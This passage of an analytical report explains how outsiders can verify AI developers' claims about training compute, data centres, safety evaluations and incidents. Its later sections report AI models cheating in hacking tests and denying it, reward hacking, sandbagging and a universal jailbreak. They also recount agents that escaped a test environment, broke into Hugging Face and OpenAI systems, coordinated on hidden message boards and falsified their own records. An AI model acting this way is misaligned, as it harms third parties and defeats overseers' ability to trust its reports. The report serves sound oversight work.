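| Cost of all phases | About $1 million | $294,000 |

If DeepSeek's figures are right, the outside estimate of the total was 3.4 times too high. That is respectable for a calculation with two borrowed inputs, but it was partly luck. Epoch AI assumed almost 100 times too many answers, but it also overestimated how busy the chips would be, assuming about the same utilisation as in V3's training and rejecting even 5% as unrealistic. The second error offset most of the first, so the cost of the first phase came out only five times too high. By Epoch AI's formula, 5.3 million answers of 4,000 tokens need only 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek used 101,000 chip-hours on them, which implies a utilisation of about 1%, or a few per cent if the answers were longer.

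The chips may have spent much of their time waiting for long answers to finish, so such a low figure does not necessarily mean that DeepSeek's new numbers were wrong. The model generated its answers in 650 rounds of 8,192, and a round may not finish until its longest answer does. Answers could run to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at about 50 tokens per second. If every round lasted as long as the limit allowed at that speed, generating the answers would take about 143 hours. DeepSeek reports 198 hours for this phase, which leaves a reasonable 55 hours or so for the rest of the work. This calculation assumes that answers were generated at the same speed in training, and the 198 hours are DeepSeek's own claim, even though they appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. But the hours are believable, and the 512 chips DeepSeek reports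 do not support the idea that it had been hiding a huge cluster.

The R1 figure has a narrow scope too. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out that the $294,000 comes on top of about $6 million for the base model. DeepSeek's table also omits the preparatory experiments on a smaller model that its paper mentions just above the table. CTV News reported the $294,000 alongside a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the $294,000 covers only the last stage of R1's training and Altman was describing the full training of other models.

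### Closed models

Outsiders can't run this check on most leading American models, because the developers publish neither parameter counts nor the number of training tokens. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of these models from whatever evidence it can find, and grades each estimate by how far off it could be. According to its guide, there is a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of three of a "Confident" estimate, a factor of ten of a "Likely" one and a factor of 31 of a "Speculative" one.

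Where the hardware is unknown too, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve to models with known compute and uses it to find how much compute would normally produce the new model's scores. To test this, it hid the known compute of several models one at a time and tried to recover it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. One of the worst was for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3, at 4.6 times its true compute. The method overestimates the compute of unusually efficient models, and V3's sceptics made the same mistake when they argued from its performance.

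The table gives some of Epoch AI's results for models from 2025. This list uses "high-precision" and "low-precision" in place of the first two grades.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Label | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Training time, hardware, and statements by xAI and its owner, Elon Musk |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Anthropic's comment that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" |
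| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with earlier Claude models and with rivals |
| o3 (OpenAI), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Above 10²⁵, no figure | Speculative | Likely base model and the company's computing resources |

Anthropic's comment about Claude 3.7 Sonnet is consistent with training compute of anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. For Opus 4, Epoch AI thought 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP probable, but an uncertainty of a factor of 31 either way would give a range of about 5 × 10²⁴ to almost 5 × 10²⁷. Epoch AI gave no figure for o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such reasoning models use a lot of extra compute when they answer, so their benchmark scores are a poor guide to their training compute.

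Epoch AI's confidence grades measure how much guesswork an estimate needed, not whether anyone outside the developer confirmed the inputs. A figure earns "Confident" if the developer reported all the details directly, because that leaves Epoch AI little room for error, but a false report would earn the same grade. Grok-3 has the best label in the table even though its estimate depends heavily on xAI's own statements.

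Several published figures for Grok 4, released in July 2025, depend on one uncertain input. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok-3 and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled up. It called the company's statements "often vague". From the estimated hours it derived an electricity use of 310 gigawatt-hours and a cost of $490 million. Two costing methods, one using rental prices and the other using the chips' purchase price plus electricity, gave the same cost. Both started from the 246 million hours, so their agreement is a check only on the prices.

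The difference in scope that caused confusion over DeepSeek also affects these companies. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and larger model. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably used more, since OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Most of that computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

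### Evidence from buildings and chips

By 2026 outsiders often knew more about a company's total computing capacity than about any one training run. The AI Chip Users explorer estimates how much computing capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. OpenAI comes first with 1.74 million (90% range 1.25 to 2.19 million), followed by Google DeepMind with 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) and Anthropic with 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). Google DeepMind's range is wide because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between the lab and its other businesses.

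Totals like these limit how much compute a developer could have used to train a single model. With 1.74 million H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, OpenAI could have performed about 10²⁸ operations, so a claim at the end of 2025 that it had trained a model with 10²⁹ would have been false. But the estimate for OpenAI relies on the company's own statements that its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 and then 1.9, which would need checking against physical evidence.

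Data centres are hard to hide because they need cooling equipment, usually on the roof or beside the building, as well as rows of backup generators and a substation. Satellite images show all of this equipment, and a series of images shows when builders cleared the land and completed the roofs. Epoch AI uses these images to estimate computing capacity.

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, then count the units and their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products gives the heat they can remove.
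2. Convert the heat into power for the computers, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat.
3. Divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,450 with those extras, so 100 megawatts would support about 69,000 of them.

The method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts for seven towers at a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska. The towers' water flow, as listed in a permit, converts to about 212 megawatts. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. That may slightly overstate its accuracy, because it adjusted the model using some of the same sites it used to measure the errors. The method can also fail badly. Epoch AI once mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was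 unrealistic for the building's size. The method does not cover standard Amazon buildings, because they have no obvious external fans.

Permits help because companies have to file them for reasons unrelated to publicity. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so an American data centre normally needs an air quality permit that lists the generators and their capacity. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though increasingly not at the largest sites. Permits also describe plans, which can change. Satellite images showed, for example, that Microsoft had paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025.

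Outside estimates are most reliable when they combine several kinds of evidence about one site. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle and OpenAI are developing, Epoch AI had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some came from reported figures and others from its own cooling and chip models. A company that claimed 300 megawatts per building would need to explain why its figure was so far above all six. Capital cost estimates are weaker evidence because Epoch AI calculates them by multiplying computing power by a standard $38 billion per gigawatt. Its $6.4 billion figure for *Huawei Horinger*, a site in Inner Mongolia, is calculated this way from an estimated 170 megawatts, so it does not show what Huawei paid.

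Chip sales are a separate check on the total. If all the developers' claims added up to more chips than the makers had sold, at least one claim would be false. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* describes a sales database that Epoch AI builds from financial reports and company disclosures. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to two million H100s. But sales figures do not show where the chips went, and an image of a roof does not show which chips are underneath. Epoch AI usually infers the type from the owner's recent purchases.

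Satellite images cannot identify which company is using a data center. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes the chips at a large site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, as only "possibly" ByteDance's. American developers rent much of their capacity, often under secret contracts. An image can confirm that a building for 100,000 chips exists and has power, but not that a particular company trained a particular model there.

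Analysts also disagree with each other. Epoch AI found that Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic was the first to reach one gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*. Outsiders can't easily tell why, because SemiAnalysis sells its data-centre model rather than publishing it, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Epoch AI publishes its methods, so its errors are easier to find.

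Its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed about 3.5 megawatts, including cooling. Even the 50,000 chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate would have needed at most about 85 megawatts, spread over several places, so satellite images would probably not have settled the argument about V3.

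## Testing safety claims with third-party evaluations

A company selling an AI model would like it to score high on a mathematics benchmark and low on a test of whether it can help someone build a weapon. Both scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability. Poor tools or too little time lowers both scores, which hurts the company on the mathematics benchmark but makes the model look safer on the weapons test.

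This can happen without any dishonesty. If a strong model does badly at mathematics, its engineers will suspect a fault in the test harness and look for it, but they may never look if the same fault lowers the model's score on a weapons test, because a low score is what everyone hoped for.

If a third-party evaluator gets a model to complete a dangerous task, the model is capable of it, regardless of what the developer found. A failed attempt shows only that one team did not succeed with its particular harness and budget. If neither the developer nor the evaluator elicited the model's capabilities well, their low scores will agree but understate what the model can do.

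A model's score can keep rising as evaluators give it a larger token budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI recommends calling such a score a lower bound. It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. A score of 5% may not be reassuring if each attempt costs $20, because an attacker who can recognise success would pay about $400 per success on average.

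### The argument for ruling out a capability

No test shows directly that a model lacks an ability. A developer that says it has ruled one out is relying on an argument with four premises:

1. The test covers the threat, so a model that could cause the harm would do well on it.
2. Elicitation was strong, so the score is close to the best that a determined user could get.
3. The model did not hold back.
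4. The score fell below a threshold that the developer had set before seeing it.

If any of these is false, the conclusion loses its support, though it may still be true.

Outsiders can often judge what an evaluation covered from the developer's own documents. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* notes that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is not enough to show that the model is weak at hacking overall. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, from early 2025, states that the company ran no tests of its own for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It relied on the British and American AI institutes for chemical risks. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tested for radiological and nuclear risks and shared only high-level results, even with Anthropic.

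A third-party evaluator may test for only some risks. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists the evaluators that one developer used. METR looked at automated AI research, rogue replication and sabotage, Apollo Research at deception, and SecureBio at biological risks. A statement that METR tested the model is therefore not evidence about biological risks. The developer published its own summary of the evaluators' findings, which is a self-disclosure even though third parties ran the tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, which reveals little about risks from a developer's internal systems.

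The best outside evidence on elicitation comes from other testers trying harder to draw out a model's abilities. UK AISI has an advantage because, as a trusted partner, it can switch off developers' hacking filters, which would otherwise lower the score. It also lets models use the open internet, as a human attacker could. Even so, it wrote in its early lessons that it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the upper limit of a model's abilities. Testers can also overstate those abilities if they refine their methods on the same tasks they later use for the test, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

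Time also limits how much effort outside evaluators can put in. UK AISI estimated that its quick automated tests would take a few days, while its most thorough tests, with full expert probing, could take several weeks. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers demand very fast results from outside evaluators, and limits on time and information raise questions about how strong the findings are. An outside test done in the week before a launch may well use weaker elicitation than the developer's own tests.

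Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would defeat even strong elicitation. UK AISI found that models could sandbag when told to but had seen no evidence of them doing so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of the institute's trends report by the law firm CMS. Apollo Research later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that high scores might block its release. By OpenAI's account, it still answered almost everything correctly. But its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of awareness that it was in an alignment test in 52% of samples, compared with none in the control condition. The result is only partly reassuring, because a model that recognises a test for sandbagging may behave differently in one it does not recognise.

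### Thresholds set in advance

Outsiders can check a threshold if the developer published and dated it before the result. In its early lessons, UK AISI describes setting such thresholds for its own tests as a long-term goal. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, though it credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in some of the company's tests.

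A numerical threshold is of little use if the test's scores cannot reach it. In one uplift study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants drafted a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average score of 80% in the group with the model would indicate a dangerous ability. It also compared that group's average with the control group's, and in its threat analysis it treated a ratio of up to 2.8 as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, a ratio of 2.1. With the control group at 24%, the group with the model could have exceeded the 2.8 limit by averaging more than 67%, but a ratio of 5 would have required an impossible average of 120%.

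Small samples are another weakness. On one programming task, Anthropic's threshold was success in 20% of trials, and the model succeeded in four of 30, or 13%. A model with a true success rate of 20% would have about a one-in-four chance of succeeding in four or fewer of 30 trials. Anthropic acknowledged that the result was close to the threshold.

Developers sometimes publish unwelcome results, which are easier to believe than reassurances. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.7% on a long virology task, between the rule-out threshold of 50% and the rule-in threshold of 80%, and Anthropic wrote that the result was inconclusive. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, and that the company would therefore test more often and speed up work on its safeguards.

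A developer can also assume that a model has a dangerous ability instead of arguing about whether it does. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, treating Sonnet 5.5 as having the capabilities that the company labels CB-1. Outsiders then need to check whether the protections work, and exactly what the model can do without them matters less.

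*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* objects to third-party evaluation as a whole. It argues that evaluation organisations let companies carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous, which puts the burden of proof on the public. A developer would accept some of that burden by publishing a complete argument for ruling out a dangerous ability, but many published arguments leave out a premise. UK AISI partly shares the concern. In its early lessons, it judged the science too immature for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe. An assessor can report that evaluators found no dangerous ability, but should not claim on that basis that the model has none.

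### The 2025 review and its retests

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argued that developers' tests were understating their models' abilities, sometimes massively. Developers kept secret most details of how they drew out those abilities in testing, so the review could not measure how common the problem was, and it described its examples as cherry-picked. In three of the examples, a later or separate test gave a much higher score.

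The most dramatic of the three examples began with CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta published in 2024. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, reran some of the tests with a harness that gave models programming tools and room to reason. The other two examples used RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. A RE-Bench score of 0 matches the solution the model starts with, and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution.

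| Test and model | Lower score | Higher score | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's buffer-overflow tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo | 0.05 (Meta) | 0.71 with one attempt, 1.00 with ten (Google) | Tools, room to reason and, for the 1.00, more attempts |
| Four RE-Bench tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 0.21 (Anthropic) | 0.51 (METR) | Anthropic modified the tasks and used different infrastructure |
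| RE-Bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 0.15 (Google) | 0.73 (Google) | Google recalculated the score by METR's method |

Meta had shown each model the code of a program and asked for an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. When Glazunov and Brand first repeated this method, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 with one attempt and 0.20 with 20 attempts. Most of the rise to 1.00 therefore came from the new harness rather than the extra attempts. The wording of the task also had a large effect. Google's smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 in the new harness with 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 once the instructions told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

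The original sources weaken this example as evidence against Meta. Stein-Perlman wrote that Meta was totally wrong to reason that its tests had ruled out dangerous abilities. But the model whose score rose from 5% to 100% was OpenAI's, and Glazunov and Brand did not retest Meta's Llama models. Meta had concluded that the models available at the time were unlikely to disrupt attack and defence. Glazunov and Brand agreed that models needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully help security researchers in their daily work. Meta's conclusion was therefore probably right at the time, although its low scores were poor evidence for it.

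The retest also had faults. For a second type of test, in which the model has to make a program crash, Glazunov and Brand reported a rise from 0.24 to 0.76. Meta's raw scores on Hugging Face show that the 0.24 belonged to a Mistral model, while GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.16. Many of the problems also had an unintended easy solution, which Glazunov and Brand found themselves and removed before running the tests again. With 20 attempts and the same method of detecting crashes, GPT-4 Turbo then scored 0.32 with Meta's instructions and 0.55 in their harness, a real improvement but a much smaller one than they first reported.

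In the Anthropic example, Stein-Perlman assumed that weaker elicitation explained the gap. In the system card, Anthropic says only that differences in infrastructure made its scores "not directly comparable" with METR's. If weaker elicitation was the cause, it lowered Anthropic's score by 0.30, ten times the improvement Anthropic measured from that model to the next, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 0.24. Anthropic based its verdict on more than RE-Bench, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also solved only 23% of a set of hard programming tasks, against a threshold of 50%.

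Google's recalculation in May 2025, which allowed several attempts, raised the score to 0.73 but did not change its conclusion that the model had not reached its level of concern for automating AI research. In the same card, Google reports that the model averages roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. The two results are compatible because an average attempt is worse than the best of several. The higher score better represents a user who can run the model several times and easily pick out the best result. Google does not state in the card what score would have changed its conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether 0.73 was still far below the threshold or whether the score played little part in the decision.

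### Newer tests by governments and METR

Outside evaluators usually use their own tests, so there is often no developer score to compare with theirs. They may also test a different claim from the developer's. OpenAI's playbook distinguishes between estimates of what a model can do at its best, tests of safeguards, and comparisons between models. A comparison needs the same tasks, budget and scoring for every model.

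In a preliminary joint assessment in 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models. This result does not rule out any particular dangerous ability.

METR's time horizons are also designed for comparisons. A time horizon is the length of task that a model is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR first estimated about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. METR's first estimate was therefore too high, the opposite of the error in the 2025 examples.

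Safeguard tests check whether an attacker can get past a model's protections. UK AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that worked across the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI described the finding in its playbook and argued that testing with simpler attacks would have understated the risk. A developer's statement that its safeguards blocked 99% of requests, for instance, could be accurate for ordinary requests but give little evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against an expert attacker.

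A model may not give dangerous help because it lacks the knowledge or because its safeguards make it refuse. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four models for both dangerous knowledge and willingness to comply. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 each answered 70–75% of questions on potentially dangerous chemistry correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of a set of dangerous requests, while o1 complied with fewer than 15%. Judging by the chemistry scores alone, a reader would have thought the two models about equally risky.

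According to Bowen and colleagues, OpenAI reported tests of both abilities and safeguards for o1, while Anthropic reported only abilities for Claude 3.5 and Google reported only safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Bowen and colleagues could not test the models without safeguards, so they measured knowledge with questions mild enough to avoid refusals. Evaluators with UK AISI's access do not need this workaround, but their scores with the filters off do not measure what an ordinary user can get from the model.

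### Rivals testing each other's models

A rival has the opposite incentive to the developer, because a bad result for the developer's model may win the rival customers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models that summer. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, but that o3 generally behaved as well as Claude models or better. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

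Anthropic's favourable finding about o3 is especially credible because it helped a competitor, OpenAI. The two companies' criticisms of each other's models are less credible because each company chose tests it had developed itself and may have known better how to elicit good behaviour from its own models. The companies had also agreed to the exchange, and each knew the other would publish too, which may have made both reports less critical. By contrast, Google's Project Zero researchers could get GPT-4 Turbo and Meta's benchmark for their retest without an agreement with either company.

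### Findings without a public response

In November 2026 Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined what companies do after outsiders find a problem. Their Belfer Center paper, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, and Casper and his colleagues classified 211 of them as adverse. A finding counted as adverse if it concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

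Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and 154 of those 179 (86%) had no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

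A company that says nothing publicly about a finding has made no claim about it that could be false. It may have fixed the problem quietly, announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, replied in private, decided that the finding was wrong, or done nothing. All five would look the same in this study, so companies acted on at least the other 25 findings.

A company's public statements can conflict with an outside evaluator's finding even if they never mention it. If a company publicly claims to have fixed every serious problem outsiders found, a single unfixed one makes the claim false. If its system card describes a safeguard as strong but omits an evaluator's successful attack on it, the card is misleading. To establish either discrepancy, an assessor would have to compare the finding with what the company published about the same model. In the first case, the assessor would also have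 to find out whether the problem remained.

The 86% figure means that an assessor seldom has public evidence of whether a company has fixed a particular problem. It is not an error rate for developers' claims, because many adverse findings contradict nothing a company has written, and evaluators tend to look where they expect trouble. The Belfer Center study recommends formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in industries such as food, drugs and transport. A second test by the same evaluator would show most directly whether a problem had been fixed.

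### Models that cheat in tests

A model's behaviour can spoil a test, whoever runs it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, UK AISI examined how five models behaved in its hacking tests. All five tried to cheat, which the institute defined as using a shortcut that was outside the scope of the task or against its rules, though none had been told to. When the institute published its first trends report, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, but this is no longer true.

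*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI detected cheating at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with 475 runs for each model. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less. UK AISI used another AI model to look for cheating, and it calls the rates lower bounds because that monitor can miss cases.

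These are rates of attempted cheating. Many attempts fail, and evaluators can disqualify the successes they catch, so an assessor should not subtract 14 points from GPT-5.4's scores. UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, none includes a successful cheat. It cannot rule out cheating that its reviewers missed.

Evaluators cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. When UK AISI asked models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. Evaluators therefore need records of what the model did and time to read them. UK AISI warns that pressure to keep up with developers' releases could make such checks difficult. It also notes that cheating significantly affected METR's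 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers have the same problem in their own tests. Anthropic disclosed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved one hacking challenge by finding the answer stored on the machine instead of using the intended vulnerability. Google wrote that it had used AI to help look for obvious cheating by Gemini 2.5 Pro and had found none. It also examined the best, median and worst runs for its RE-Bench results. These checks make the scores more credible, but outsiders who cannot see the transcripts have to trust the company's account of the checks.

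Undetected cheating by a model usually inflates its score, while weak elicitation lowers it. These errors can partly cancel, so a developer and an outside evaluator may get similar scores despite making different errors. A score inflated by cheating flatters the developer in a mathematics test, but in a test of dangerous abilities it makes the model look more dangerous.

Evaluators still have to decide how cheating should affect their assessment of a model's danger. A model that skips a hacking task by breaking into the computer that marks it has not shown the skill the task was meant to measure, but it has shown some skill at hacking. Counting the run simply as a failure would hide that. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which apparent successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result depends on that judgement. For GPT-5.4, the choice of whether to disqualify such runs changed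 METR's estimate by a factor of about two.

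## Checking accounts of incidents and other internal events

An assessor cannot re-run a past event, so they have to check a developer's account of it against other people's accounts and any surviving records. This works best for specific details, such as the date staff noticed a problem, because vague accounts seldom contradict each other.

| Source | What it can offer | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
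| The developer | Logs and internal messages that nobody else has | It chooses what to publish and may be facing lawsuits |
| The affected party | A record of what reached its own systems, and when | It often cannot tell who was responsible, and may play down its own security failures |
| Outside investigators | A reading of internal records by people who do not work for the company | The company may set the scope, select the data and redact the report |
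| Journalists with unnamed sources | Facts the company has not disclosed | Readers cannot judge what the sources know or want, and several articles may rely on the same person |
| Current and former staff | First-hand knowledge of decisions | They see only part of the company, and may have a grievance, shares or a confidentiality agreement |
| Court filings | Internal documents and sworn testimony | A complaint gives one side's allegations, and the evidence may follow years later |
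| Archived pages | The exact wording on a given date | They prove what somebody published, not that it was true |

An assessor should check whether two accounts rest on different records before counting them as separate confirmation. In the best-documented AI incident so far, the accounts rested partly on different records.

### The Hugging Face incident, account by account

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. AI agents running on those models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face gave the first public account on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found the intrusion itself but did not know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the cause.

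At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, two OpenAI employees described the events (SC Media, 2026). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presented the results of an outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

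| Date | Account | What was new or changed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face's notice | An autonomous agent system had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. |
| 21 July | OpenAI's disclosure | OpenAI's own models were behind the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI described another, stronger one as "pre-release". |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's technical timeline | The attack ran from 9 to 13 July and involved about 17,600 actions. |
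| 28 July | OpenAI's update | The "pre-release" model was an internal prototype never meant for release. Agents had also used four accounts on four other services. |
| From 29 July | Hugging Face's corrections | The cloud company Modal had not been hacked. Hugging Face also revised its wording on the attack's length and on answer keys. |
| 5 August | OpenAI's talk | Agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and had also broken into OpenAI's own systems. |
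| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report | Staff had seen warning signs in May and June. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own role. |
| 26 August | The outside investigation | About 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Some had falsified their own records. |

Some of these changes are normal progress in an investigation. OpenAI's word "pre-release" had suggested a product on its way to customers, and the 28 July update removed that impression. OpenAI kept the original text below the update, so readers can still compare the two.

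Hugging Face's first correction was harder to notice. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the company "quietly" edited its timeline on 29 July to clear Modal. According to Modal, the agents had only got into an application that one of its customers had left open to the internet. OpenAI later gave the same account.

Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists the other corrections. Hugging Face clarified that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside its own systems. It also softened a statement about answer keys, and now describes five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to benchmark challenges and solutions. An assessor who cited the timeline on 28 July would have repeated wording that Hugging Face changed within days, so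 it helps to give the date of the version used.

The most reliable facts are those that both companies' records support. Hugging Face reported that it cut off the agents on 13 July, and Wijk and colleagues found agents in OpenAI's transcripts discovering that day that their access no longer worked. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

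Even good accounts of the same incident may give different dates. OpenAI starts its account of the intrusion on 8 July, when agents regained internet access, while Hugging Face starts on 9 July, with the first action it could recover. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July. All three dates can be right, but an assessor has to say which step each refers to.

### Press accounts of the incident

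Reporters at the Black Hat talk disagreed about when agents had taken over Artifactory, a service that OpenAI ran to supply its agents with software. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* (2026) points out that SC Media placed the takeover between 4 and 6 July and The Register on 26 June. OpenAI's technical report later confirmed that agents gained administrator access on 26 June. SC Media had given the dates when the service failed, late on 4 July, and when OpenAI brought a rebuilt version online, on 6 July.

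For a talk like this, the recording is a better source than any article about it. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, built a chronology from the video, which readers can check. Willison's favourite detail was that OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. OpenAI's report, published 19 days later, describes the same episode.

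Even careful journalism can contain small errors. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), published in August, dated Hugging Face's timeline to 29 July, although Forlini's own article of 29 July had dated it to 27 July. The August article also gave the outside team's period as 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, though nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. Neither error affects the story, but an assessor who compiled a chronology from press reports would repeat both.

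### When OpenAI knew

OpenAI wrote in its post of 21 July that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". In the next paragraph, it acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the attack. OpenAI did not say in the post when its team discovered the activity. According to Forlini, Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's notice, and that employees began to see signs of an escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

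OpenAI's technical report confirmed this. On 17 July, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the two companies compared their findings on 20 July. Hugging Face told OpenAI that its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. The 21 July sentence was accurate about the alert, but it omitted that the alert came six days after the attack ended and that Hugging Face had helped make the connection.

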